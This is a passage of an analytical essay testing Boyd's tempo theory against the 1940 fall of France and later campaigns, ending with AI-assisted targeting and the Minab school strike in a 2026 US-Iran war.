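Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May. The best French and British forces drove north into Belgium to meet the attack. Meanwhile, most of Germany's armoured divisions came through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow roads further south. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel coast a week later, cutting off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. According to Shuster's *Trying Not to Lose It* (2023), the two sides were roughly equal in strength, except that Germany had the larger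 air force.

If Boyd was right, French orders should have been out of date by the time they arrived, reserves should have reached the battle too late to help, and commanders should have lost control while most of their army could still fight. An army that was simply slow might also act too late. But Boyd's theory further predicts that each correction lags further behind events than the one before, so the French should have become slower as the battle went on.

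### Methodical battle

French officers trained for what they called methodical battle. Infantry and tanks advanced a few kilometres behind an artillery barrage, then stopped while the guns moved up and the commander prepared the next step. The doctrine came from the First World War, when infantry who attacked without enough artillery died in huge numbers. It put the commander at the rear, beside a telephone, where he could coordinate everyone.

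If the enemy broke through, the commander was supposed to *colmater*, or plug the gap. He would move reserves in front of the attackers, shell them, and then retake the lost ground. This had worked in 1918 because attackers on foot grew tired and outran their supplies. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, the French were sure in 1940 that the German breakthrough would stall in the same way.

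France's high command had three headquarters. General Gamelin, the supreme commander, worked at Vincennes, on the edge of Paris. General Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, was at La Ferté-sous-Jouarre, further east, and General Doumenc ran the general staff from Montry, between the two. Gamelin's headquarters had no radio, so he depended on the telephone, couriers and visits by car.

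The German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French, according to HistoryNet. Its officers led from near the front and had the freedom of action that Boyd described. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days to do anything, according to HistoryNet's review of a history of the campaign. If the Germans took ten minutes and the French two days, the French took nearly 300 times as long. The recorded times at Sedan, where the Germans made their most important river crossing, show a much smaller gap.

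### An attack four days early

At 7.30 a.m. on 13 May, the commander of the French corps at Sedan telephoned the 55th Infantry Division, which held the river there. He told its commander that the Germans were unlikely to attack for another four to six days because they hadn't yet brought up their artillery and ammunition. The Germans attacked at 4 p.m. the same day. *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988), a U.S. Army officer's thesis that draws on the war diary of General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps, describes the call.

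The French estimate was reasonable for an army that waited for its artillery. The Germans mostly replaced the missing guns with aircraft, 900 to 1,000 of them in the hour before the crossing. Because they skipped the wait for artillery, which was the slowest step, they didn't have to move faster than the French expected.

The Germans had also done much of the thinking beforehand. Guderian's staff had rehearsed a river crossing on the Moselle eight weeks earlier. On the night of 12 May his chief of staff took the order from that exercise, changed the dates and times, and added the latest details. He issued it at 8.15 the next morning.

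Guderian himself had wanted to wait until 14 May so that he could bring more artillery forward. His superior, General Ewald von Kleist, refused. Kleist also wanted a different bombing plan from the one Guderian had arranged, but his order came too late for the air force to carry out, so the pilots flew the original plan. The late order did no harm because the air force already had a good plan.

Guderian's three armoured divisions were all supposed to cross the river at the same time, but only the 1st Panzer Division crossed quickly. The 10th gained a small foothold and suffered heavy casualties. The 2nd arrived late and got almost nobody across that day. Guderian had taken heavy artillery from both of them to support the 1st, and the bombers had missed the bunkers facing the 10th. His chief of staff blamed their failures on a lack of fire support. The three divisions had the same commander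 and the same battle plan, so their different results are good evidence that firepower, as well as tempo, got the Germans across.

Hermann Balck, one of the generals whom Boyd's associates later interviewed, led the infantry regiment that went furthest. It had broken through the main French defences by 8.30 p.m., and by midnight some of his men were about six kilometres beyond the river.

### Tanks that had not arrived

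That evening the French 55th Division panicked. The bombing had cut its telephone lines within half an hour, and rumours spread that German tanks had reached Bulson, a village behind the French position. Thousands of men fled, some as far as Reims, 80 kilometres away. Rothbrust reports that many of them had never seen a German soldier, and that the bombing had killed fewer people than the first reports suggested. The neighbouring 71st Division had also collapsed by the end of the next day, almost without fighting.

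No German tank had crossed the river at Sedan when the panic began. The first bridge opened to traffic at 2 a.m., and tanks reached Bulson at about 7.

According to RallyPoint's *Dark Days of Spring*, General Georges sat down in an armchair with his head in his hands in the early hours of 14 May. He said that two divisions had run away and that there were reports of German tanks in Bulson. Doumenc tried to interest him in the map and pointed out that three French armoured divisions were still intact and could attack the bridgehead.

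This looks like the command paralysis Boyd described, and it came well before the French army was destroyed. But Boyd's mechanism requires the enemy to keep changing the situation, and the Germans at Sedan had made only one large move that day. The bombing and a false rumour caused the rest of the effect. Georges also recovered quickly. By the evening of 14 May he was angrily demanding a counterattack, and he telephoned at 7.15 the next morning to demand it again.

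By contrast, General Huntziger, who commanded the army responsible for Sedan, was slow because he was confident. When he heard that forty German infantrymen had crossed the river, he replied, "There will be just that number of prisoners."

Breaking a force's communications can also make it fight longer. On 10 May, German troops who had landed from light aircraft cut Belgian telephone lines and blocked the roads around the village of Bodange. At 1 p.m. the Belgian headquarters sent an order to retreat, but it never reached the company in the village, whose last instructions were to hold its ground. The company delayed the leading troops of the 1st Panzer Division until 5.30 p.m., when it ran out of ammunition.

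### Nine hours to issue an order

At 7 p.m. on 13 May, General Lafontaine of the 55th Division received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. He issued the order to attack nine hours later. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, attributes the delay partly to his training in careful preparation, but he also had poor communications, and the roads were full of fleeing soldiers.

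During those nine hours the Germans built their bridge and began driving tanks across it. At 6.30 a.m. a German aircrew reported French tanks approaching. The 1st Panzer Division sent a tank regiment to Bulson, and it arrived half an hour later, shortly before the French attacked.

The French did well at first, but more German tanks kept arriving. According to Chemins de mémoire, a French government website, the 7th Tank Battalion retreated after two hours of fighting, while four other battalions that were ready to join in received no orders. Rothbrust thinks the day might have gone differently if the French had attacked an hour earlier, because Balck's infantry had no tanks or heavy artillery with them. An attack at midnight would have met no German tanks.

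This is the best evidence for Boyd in the campaign. The French reserve was close and strong enough to cause the Germans serious trouble, but it arrived a few hours too late.

### The attack that Flavigny cancelled

A much stronger French force was on its way to Sedan. The 3rd Armoured Division, under General Brocard, had 138 tanks, about half of them modern types with thicker armour than any German tank. At 4 p.m. on 12 May it received orders to move 60 kilometres towards the front. Its last vehicles arrived 38 hours later, at 6 a.m. on 14 May.

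An hour before that, Brocard's corps commander, General Flavigny, had told him to attack the same morning. Brocard asked for another day. He said his tanks needed five or six hours to refuel, two or three to drive to the starting line, and another two or three to refuel again. In rough country his heaviest tanks could run for only about two hours on a full load of fuel. The two men eventually agreed on 2 p.m.

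According to Weapons and Warfare, Brocard's order reached his own headquarters between 8 and 9 a.m., and he passed it to his units between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. The first tanks moved at 1 p.m., and the force was ready to attack at 5.30 p.m.

The headquarters can have spent at most three of those twelve and a half hours deciding what to do, because it passed the order on within three hours of receiving it. If it had decided instantly, the tanks would have been ready at 2.30 p.m. at the earliest, making the response at most about 1.3 times as fast. Sending the order took five or six hours in total, so working radios could have saved more time than faster thinking.

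The delay may even have helped the French. By late afternoon, Guderian's 1st and 2nd Panzer Divisions had turned west and exposed their flank. The 1st Panzer Brigade reported that it had no ammunition or fuel. Weapons and Warfare says the few Germans left to guard the bridgehead wouldn't have had "the slightest chance" against Flavigny.

That is probably too confident. Rothbrust places part of the 10th Panzer Division on high ground to the south-east by 4 p.m., and reports that German engineers, reconnaissance troops and anti-tank gunners helped stop several French attacks further west. But Flavigny's attack made sense even if the outcome was uncertain.

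The toy model of stale orders gives a rough idea of how lucky the French were that their order still fitted the situation. The important changes at Sedan were the crossing at 4 p.m., the bridge at 2 a.m., the arrival of tanks in Bulson at 7 a.m. and the turn west at 3 p.m., or about one every eight hours. At that rate, an order that took twelve and a half hours to carry out had a 21% chance of still fitting the situation (*e*^(−12.5/8)), compared with 78% for an order that took two hours. The French order did still fit, but Flavigny cancelled it.

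On his way to the front he had met soldiers who told him that hundreds or even thousands of German tanks were coming. He later explained that he "wished to avoid disaster". He spread his own tanks along a 20-kilometre line, with one heavy tank and two light ones blocking each road. The French called these groups *bouchons*, or corks.

Huntziger had made this decision easier. He had ordered Flavigny to seal off the German breakthrough first and to counterattack once he had stopped the enemy. Flavigny had to spread his tanks out to seal off the breakthrough but keep them together to counterattack, and a commander who expected the worst would naturally start with the defensive task.

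### Another attempt the next day

At 8 a.m. on 15 May, after Georges's call that morning, Huntziger ordered a new attack. Flavigny received the order at 8.30 and met his generals at 10. He set the attack for 2 p.m., then postponed it to 4 and then to 6.30. Some officers couldn't find their own tanks, and most of the radios had failed because nobody had had time to recharge the batteries. At 6.15 Flavigny cancelled the attack again.

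Two companies of heavy tanks didn't hear about the cancellation in time. They attacked alone, without infantry or artillery, and most German shells bounced off them. The Germans put two of the tanks out of action before the rest turned back.

Flavigny's last planned start was ten hours after he received the order, compared with twelve and a half the day before. There are too few cases to be certain, but they show no sign that the French were becoming slower. The French seem to have been slow throughout, and on 15 May they also had to collect tanks that Flavigny himself had scattered.

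The other French armoured divisions did no better. The 1st set off late on 14 May because its orders were sent late, and it met columns of refugees on the roads. Its commander had put the fuel trucks at the back, so they took hours to reach the tanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, General Erwin Rommel's division found two battalions of the 1st's heavy tanks refuelling on 15 May. The 2nd Armoured Division was travelling with its tanks on trains and its other vehicles on the road when the Germans drove between them. The 4th, under Colonel Charles de Gaulle, was still forming. Chemins de mémoire says it had 34 new heavy tanks, but that others were old or not properly run in.

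### How much faster were the Germans?

Guderian's turn to the west on the afternoon of 14 May makes a good comparison with Flavigny's attack. At 1.30 p.m. Guderian visited the headquarters of the 1st Panzer Division and asked its commander and operations officer what they thought of turning west. By 2 p.m. he had issued the orders from his command vehicle. The infantry set off at 3 p.m. and attacked at 3.30.

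| Task | French time | German time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an armoured division towards the front | 60 km in 38 hours | 20 km in 4 hours | about 3 |
| Getting from a plan to an attack on 14 May | 12½ hours, then cancelled | 2 hours | about 6 |
| Responding to the enemy near Bulson | 9 hours to issue an order | ½ hour to reach the village | about 18 |

The tasks compared here weren't equal. Guderian's men were already together and fighting, while Brocard's had just finished a long journey. Lafontaine had to organise an attack at night among fleeing soldiers, while the German regiment that reached Bulson only had to drive there. The German speed in the first row also covers only the fastest part of the march, since traffic jams had left some vehicles still in Germany on the first evening. The ratio for two similar units doing similar work was probably closer to three than to eighteen.

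### The Germans' own delays

German generals tried several times to stop their own advance. Kleist approved Guderian's plan to continue west on the evening of 14 May, changed his mind four hours later, and relented after a half-hour argument. During the night of 15 May the army high command ordered a halt because it feared the French would cut off the leading divisions. Guderian threatened to disobey, and the high command withdrew the order. Rommel turned off his radios during a night advance so that nobody could call him back.

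The German high command also misread the battle. It expected a powerful counterattack from the south, which the French couldn't organise, even though its own intelligence staff had noticed that France was moving no large reserves towards Sedan. Germany's higher headquarters often lagged behind events as well, but its field commanders could act without them. Lafontaine and Flavigny had much less practice at acting independently.

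Guderian's disobedience turned out well partly because Flavigny didn't attack. If Flavigny had attacked, historians might now call the turn west the kind of reckless haste that General Patton warned against.

Fatigue was also beginning to slow the Germans. On the evening of 15 May, Balck ordered an attack on the village of Bouvellemont. His men had not eaten all day and were almost out of ammunition, and his officers asked for a night's rest. Balck said he would take the village himself and started walking towards it. His troops followed him and captured it, but an army can't rely on this kind of leadership to keep exhausted men advancing day after day.

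### Why historians disagree

Tempo is only one explanation for the French defeat. Porch (2022), in *Case Yellow*, describes a debate between historians who blame deep weaknesses in French politics and society and those who blame the circumstances of May 1940. Those circumstances included surprise, the speed of the German advance and Gamelin's plan to send his best forces into Belgium.

Shuster considers that plan the main cause. Gamelin's first version kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, but by March 1940 he had decided to send it to Breda, in the Netherlands, to join up with the Dutch. At the pace of Brocard's division, the 80 kilometres from Reims to Sedan would have taken just over two days, and the roughly 210 kilometres from Breda five and a half. A slow army with a reserve near Reims might therefore have had a better chance than a much quicker one with its reserve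 in the Netherlands.

In *Strange Victory* (2000), the American historian Ernest May stresses that the location of the main attack surprised the French. He argues that if Allied leaders had taken seriously even the possibility of an attack through the Ardennes, France would almost certainly not have lost when and how it did. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* explains that French generals worried more about a gap in the natural defences east of Sedan. They left Sedan itself to a division of older reservists. The French made this error of orientation months before the Germans began to outpace them.

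Robert Doughty, another American historian, puts more weight on methodical battle. In *The Breaking Point* (1990) he shows how French training and centralised command left units at Sedan unable to adapt when the battle didn't follow the plan. He also credits much of the crossing to German infantry and engineers, who did most of the fighting on the river before the tanks arrived. Julian Jackson's *The Fall of France* (2003) likewise treats the defeat as mainly military, and rejects the idea that French society was too rotten to fight.

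Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013) that neither side's plan made the result inevitable and that execution amid friction and the fog of war decided it. He also denies that Germany had prepared for a lightning war. Most of its generals expected a long one, and the thrust through the Ardennes was a gamble. HistoryNet's reviewer found this a little hard to accept, writing that the campaign Frieser describes "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg" because it moved at top speed and bewildered much of the enemy.

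The Germans had some luck. Rommel's men first crossed the Meuse on an old weir, which the French had left standing because they feared that destroying it would lower the river too much. At Sedan, Guderian's engineers had 70 metres of bridge for a crossing just under 70 metres wide. If an enemy aircraft had destroyed one section, they would have had to borrow another from elsewhere while the tanks waited. About 150 Allied bombers attacked on 14 May, but in small groups, and the bridge survived. Of the 71 British bombers, 41 returned.

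The fighting near Gembloux, in Belgium, helps to separate these causes. On 14 and 15 May, French troops there held off two German armoured divisions, which lost about a third of their tanks. The attackers had the same training and doctrine as Guderian's men, and the defenders belonged to the same army as Lafontaine's. But the French had put good divisions near Gembloux, with plenty of artillery, because they expected the main attack there. The defenders fell back when the collapse further south threatened to cut them off. German tempo evidently had much less effect on well-prepared troops in the right place.

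At Monthermé, north of Sedan, the French also held up a German armoured corps for two days. Then the Ninth Army began to withdraw from the river, and Weapons and Warfare reports that the Germans broke through early on 15 May. Here the French command gave way before its troops did, as Boyd would have predicted, although by then the Germans had crossed the river to the north and south.

### The Somme and the Aisne

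General Maxime Weygand replaced Gamelin on 19 May and prepared a new line along the rivers Somme and Aisne. He told his troops to turn villages and woods into strongpoints that could fire in every direction, and to keep fighting even after tanks had passed them. Gunners used ordinary field guns against the tanks. With these standing orders, the defenders depended much less on quick instructions from headquarters.

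A French counterattack at Rethel on 20 May was an early sign that slow responses could still work behind a river. German infantry attacked at 6 a.m. and crossed the Aisne. The French counterattacked at 4 p.m. with two battalions of infantry and two heavy tanks. According to Fire and Fury's *The Battle on the Aisne River in May-June 1940*, from a wargaming website, they killed, captured or drove back every German who had crossed. The French response took ten hours, which was no better than Flavigny's timing, but the Germans had not turned their foothold into a breakthrough.

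When the Germans attacked the Somme line on 5 June, the French fought hard. Kleist's tanks made little progress around Amiens and Péronne, and after several days the German high command moved them to another sector. But France had only about sixty divisions left to face more than a hundred German ones, and few reserves behind the strongpoints. Rommel broke through further west, the Aisne line gave way soon after the attack there on 9 June, and the Germans entered Paris on 14 June.

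The paralysis of mid-May did not last. French soldiers and commanders adapted within about three weeks, and then lost mainly because they were outnumbered. German tempo contributed to that shortage, since the Germans had trapped many of the missing divisions in Belgium. Communications broke down again during the retreat. Weygand's headquarters moved to a castle at Briare that had a single telephone, and HistoryNet notes that the operator took her lunch break from noon until 2.

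### What tempo explains

Tempo best explains why the French failed to repair the breach at Sedan. A counterattack a few hours earlier on 14 May could have caught Balck's infantry without tank support, and a command system with good radios could have launched one. Tempo doesn't explain why the French put a weak division at Sedan and sent their best reserve to the Netherlands. Those decisions let a small difference in speed have large consequences. With a strong reserve near Reims, the French might have lost the race to Bulson and still stopped Guderian a day or two later.

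The Germans gained their advantage by doing most things perhaps three to six times as fast as the French, and they owed much of that speed to radios, rehearsals and officers who didn't wait for permission. Being thousands of times faster at thinking alone would have changed much less than one might expect. Guderian's engineers began their bridge at 8.15 p.m. and finished it at 2 a.m., and no tank could cross it before then, however fast the staff thought.

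## What fast campaigns since 1940 achieved

Germany defeated France completely in 1940 but still lost the war. The Strategy Bridge's *Surprise and Shock in Warfare* (2020) compares that campaign with the Battle of Chancellorsville in 1863, where a Confederate army outflanked a larger Union army and won a crushing victory, though the Confederacy also lost its war. Historians have enough battles to measure how much surprise and shock help in them, but wars are much rarer, so historians have to compare a few cases.

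### What surprise is worth in a battle

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and historian, called surprise the greatest multiplier of combat power, his measure of an army's fighting strength. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), he estimated that complete surprise multiplied combat power by about 2.24 and minor surprise by 1.10. The effect lasted three days and shrank by a third each day. If that means a third of the original bonus, an army that achieves complete surprise fights as if it were 2.24 times as strong on the first day, 1.83 times on the second and 1.41 times on the third.

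These numbers depend heavily on Dupuy's judgment. He compared the results of past engagements with his model's predictions, used the difference to estimate the effect of surprise, and never tested the estimates against his data. An analyst decided whether the surprise in each battle was complete, substantial or minor, and knowing who won could easily influence that choice. According to a critique on The Dupuy Institute's website, combat power is also not observed directly but calculated from formulas that score weapons and adjust for circumstances. *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)* (Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) describes a database of 601 battles and engagements that Dupuy's organisation built for the U.S. Army, but the database was completed in 1984, seven years after he published his first multipliers.

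A reader's comment below Woodford's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019) quotes a much bigger claim from Storr's *The Human Face of War*, that surprise normally has "an effect greater than a 10:1 force ratio". The reader thought the figure came from a 1993 memorandum by Britain's Defence Operational Analysis Establishment, but hadn't seen the memorandum.

The same battles could produce both 2.24 and 10. Suppose an army's odds of winning rise in proportion to *Rᵇ*, where *R* is the ratio of its troops to the enemy's and *b* measures how much numbers matter. If surprise multiplies the odds by *s*, it is worth the same as multiplying the troops by:

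*equivalent force ratio = s^(1/b)*

Suppose surprise makes the odds of success four times better. If doubling the army makes them 3.4 times better (*b* = 1.75), surprise is worth as much as having 2.2 times as many troops. If doubling the army makes them only 1.5 times better (*b* = 0.6), surprise is worth as much as having ten times as many. These inputs are invented, but they show that a ratio as large as Storr's may arise partly because numbers mattered little in the battles he had in mind.

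Surprise might have a large effect because soldiers usually fight well below their ability. David Rowland and other British government analysts compared real battles with field trials in which soldiers fired harmless lasers at each other. Rowland reports in *The Stress of Battle* (2006) that defenders in real battles caused far fewer casualties than the trials suggested they could. If fear already stops many soldiers from fighting effectively, an attack from an unexpected direction could stop many more. But Rowland had to infer the effect of stress from this gap, and other differences between trials and battles could have contributed to it.

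Surprising the enemy seems to help more than knowing more than he does. Woodford describes a 2004 study for the Pentagon in which better information increased combat power, though perhaps by less than military writers had assumed, and surprise increased it more. Better information helped mainly by preventing surprise. These results are tentative, and nobody has funded a follow-up. If they are right, fast analysis may be more useful for protecting an army than for attacking the enemy.

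None of this measures tempo directly, since an attacker can achieve surprise after months of slow preparation or move quickly without surprising anyone. Campaigns give more direct evidence. The main questions for each one are how large the tempo advantage was, whether the enemy's command broke down, and what stopped the faster side.

### The Soviet Union in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and reached Smolensk, about 630 kilometres from the border, in 24 days, an average of 26 kilometres a day. Soviet orders quickly stopped matching the situation at the front. On the first evening, Moscow told its armies to counterattack and capture the area around Lublin, in German-occupied Poland, within two days. Most of those armies were already struggling to hold their own positions. General Pavlov, who commanded the forces in Belarus, lost contact with his armies, and Stalin had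 him shot a month later.

After Smolensk, the Germans advanced about another 340 kilometres towards Moscow in the 142 days before the Soviet counteroffensive of 5 December, or 2.4 kilometres a day. Hitler caused part of the delay by sending tanks south to Kiev, where they helped capture hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers. Distance caused much of the rest. Trucks wore out on bad roads, and engineers had to convert the Soviet railways to a narrower gauge before German trains could use them.

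The Soviet Union also kept raising new armies. On 11 August General Franz Halder, chief of the German army staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Soviet commands broke down several times that year, but the country had enough land and people to recover.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with a 100-hour ground attack. The coalition had already bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days, so many of the troops it overran were short of supplies and unwilling to fight. This makes it difficult to say how much the speed of the ground attack contributed to the victory. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the result was so one-sided because the Iraqis made mistakes that advanced weapons let the coalition exploit.

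Iraq's high command was slow but kept functioning. On the second night it ordered a sensible retreat from Kuwait, and Republican Guard units turned to face the American attack from the west. Much of the Guard escaped. President George H. W. Bush then halted the attack because the coalition had achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait. Tempo helped to decide this war partly because that aim was limited. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and had enough troops left to crush uprisings over the following weeks.

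The 2003 invasion of Iraq aimed to remove Saddam Hussein. American forces crossed from Kuwait on 20 March and took central Baghdad on 9 April, advancing roughly 500 kilometres in 20 days. Although they had satellites and computers, their average of about 25 kilometres a day was close to that of the German advance to Smolensk in 1941.

Iraqi command did collapse this time, but Saddam had weakened it himself by limiting his generals' contact with each other, because he feared a coup. According to the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), which drew on American researchers' interviews with captured commanders, he told his generals on 2 April that the attack from the south was a trick and that the main one would come from Jordan. American tanks were crossing the Euphrates that day. He would have been just as wrong if they had advanced at half the speed.

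The fighting then continued for years. Of the nearly 4,500 American service members who died by the time the troops left in 2011, about 140 died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003. The insurgents had no single headquarters to paralyse, and in some ways they could adapt faster than the Pentagon. A bomb-maker could switch to a new kind of trigger within weeks, but the Pentagon didn't start buying mine-resistant trucks in large numbers until 2007.

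The collapse of Iraq's command also made the occupation harder, because no one could order the whole army back to its barracks. The American-led occupation authority formally disbanded the army in May, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia also hoped for a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, on the first day, and ground columns soon approached the city. *Tales of the Unexpected Russian Surprise?* quotes a description of the first 72 hours as "shock and mutual surprise". Part of the surprise was how little anyone had done about the warnings that Western intelligence agencies had shared with Kyiv since late 2021.

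The Ukrainian command survived. President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, local units fought without waiting for detailed orders, and artillery made Hostomel's runway too dangerous for Russia to fly in reinforcements. Russian vehicles, many of them short of fuel, queued for miles on the roads north of the city. Russia pulled back from Kyiv within six weeks.

That September, Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line in the Kharkiv region and said it had recaptured more than 6,000 square kilometres in less than two weeks. Some Russian units fled and left working tanks behind. But as in 1941, the slower side had enough land and people to recover. Russia withdrew behind a river and called up about 300,000 reservists, and the front stabilised.

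Drones have since slowed both armies' advances, even though they make individual strikes faster. A drone operator can find a vehicle and hit it within minutes, and each army has thousands of operators. Tanks that gather for a breakthrough risk attack before they set off, so soldiers often move in small groups on foot. Russia took about ten months to capture Bakhmut, a city with about 70,000 people before the war.

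A fast strike can take a long time to prepare. On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones flew out of trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia and attacked the bombers there. Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them, but the attack barely moved the front.

Ukrainian drone makers have been cautious about letting software choose targets. One of them, Matviyuk, says in Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven, an American AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures may not describe the system that the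 United States used in Iran two years later.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Experts told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that this was about twice the scale of the opening "Shock and Awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003.

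Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the White House counted over 13,000 targets by the war's 38th day, of which over 2,000 belonged to Iran's command-and-control system. The White House said all of them were legitimate military targets, but news organisations found destroyed civilian buildings.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources into a single picture. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), it identifies possible targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage after a strike. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select the targets. Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven. Defense One describes it as an add-on that coordinated other parts of the system and made the system easier to use, but did not directly recommend targets. Klare gives Claude a larger role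 and describes a combined system that could produce ranked target lists.

Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of U.S. Central Command, said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

Palantir has made a stronger claim. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the company's chief technology officer said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. If he is right, the labour required fell by a factor of 650 to 1,300, but the work was only 13 times faster.

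The Rudaw piece also cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after it gained language models, up from fewer than 100. At that rate it could have processed the White House's 13,000 targets in less than three days. Actual strikes averaged about 340 a day, and about 320 after the first day. The supply of aircraft and missiles and the need to find new targets probably set the pace, so processing targets even faster might not have sped up the campaign much.

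### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

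Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. The officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times said some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blamed people, saying that the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the day or two before the attack.

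The New York Times (2026) noted that information sometimes goes unchecked in the opening days of a war. However, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said officials had bypassed the targeting platform's warnings that the intelligence was out of date, and had done so for "expediency".

All these accounts are compatible with outdated intelligence having caused the mistake. Haste made it harder to catch. The demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise the targets, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No one from that team reviewed the site. The attackers had chosen when to start the war and the target was a fixed building, so another day of checking it would probably have done very little harm to their campaign.

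A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day. The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Independent investigators haven't reached conclusions about the software. By late September the Pentagon hadn't released its own report, and the United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school.

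### How Iran kept fighting

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with its defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. Cooper himself said that Iran still launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war, according to DefenseScoop, so killing the leadership does not seem to have paralysed the command.

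Iran had prepared for such an attack since the mid-2000s, after watching the American invasion of Iraq. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) explains that Mohammad Ali Jafari, a Guard commander, divided the force's command into 31 cells that could operate alone. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on the second day that units were following general instructions given in advance. They could therefore keep fighting without new orders from Tehran.

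Early in the war, Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that Iran's continuing attacks implied its command system still worked, "at least for now". He doubted that Iran could replace the missiles it used. Ten days into the war, Cooper said Iranian attacks had fallen "drastically". This isn't good evidence that the command system had broken down, because destroyed launchers or a decision to save missiles could also explain the fall. *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), a commentary from the end of September, points out that Iran's political system had not collapsed.

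Iran also had an effective slow response. It largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's energy shipments, and warned ships of the danger of mines on unauthorised routes. A mine can remain a threat for weeks without anyone making another decision. The two sides reached a ceasefire in June, but fighting resumed, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over in July (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*).

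The war was still unresolved on 1 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the American attack a "clear miscalculation" and expected the impasse to last (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026). Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement. Iran's chief negotiator called the situation "neither war nor peace" (Global Times, *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions*, 2026).

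The war was still a burden on both sides. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year before, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Gulf producers were exporting about 80% as much oil as before the war, and about two-thirds of those shipments went through the strait in convoys under American protection.

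### When tempo decided the outcome

| Campaign | Command on the slower side | Ability to recover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | Centralised | Few reserves, little room to retreat | Armistice after six weeks |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Centralised | Vast territory, new armies | Germany stopped near Moscow |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Centralised | Little room inside Kuwait | Iraq expelled, Saddam still in power |
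| Iraq, 2003 | Centralised | Little outside help or room | Government fell in three weeks, then insurgency |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Local units could act alone | Large country, foreign support | Russia withdrew |
| Iran, 2026 | Cells with advance instructions | Large country, control of a vital strait | Impasse after nine months |

Tempo worked best against an enemy with a centralised command and little depth, when the attacker could finish the war before the enemy recovered. Depth may matter more than how a command is organised. Stalin's command was highly centralised and broke down badly, but the Soviet Union survived because it could lose armies and raise more. Iran's decentralised command helped it keep fighting but didn't protect the country from thousands of strikes.

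Six cases are too few to separate the effect of tempo from the effects of other factors. In France, Kuwait and Iraq, the faster side also had the stronger air force, which would have greatly helped even a slower attacker. Its large armies also took ground while the enemy was still confused. The American campaign against Iran relied on aircraft and missiles, which could kill Iran's leaders on the first day but couldn't occupy the country before others replaced them.

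## How much extra thinking time is worth

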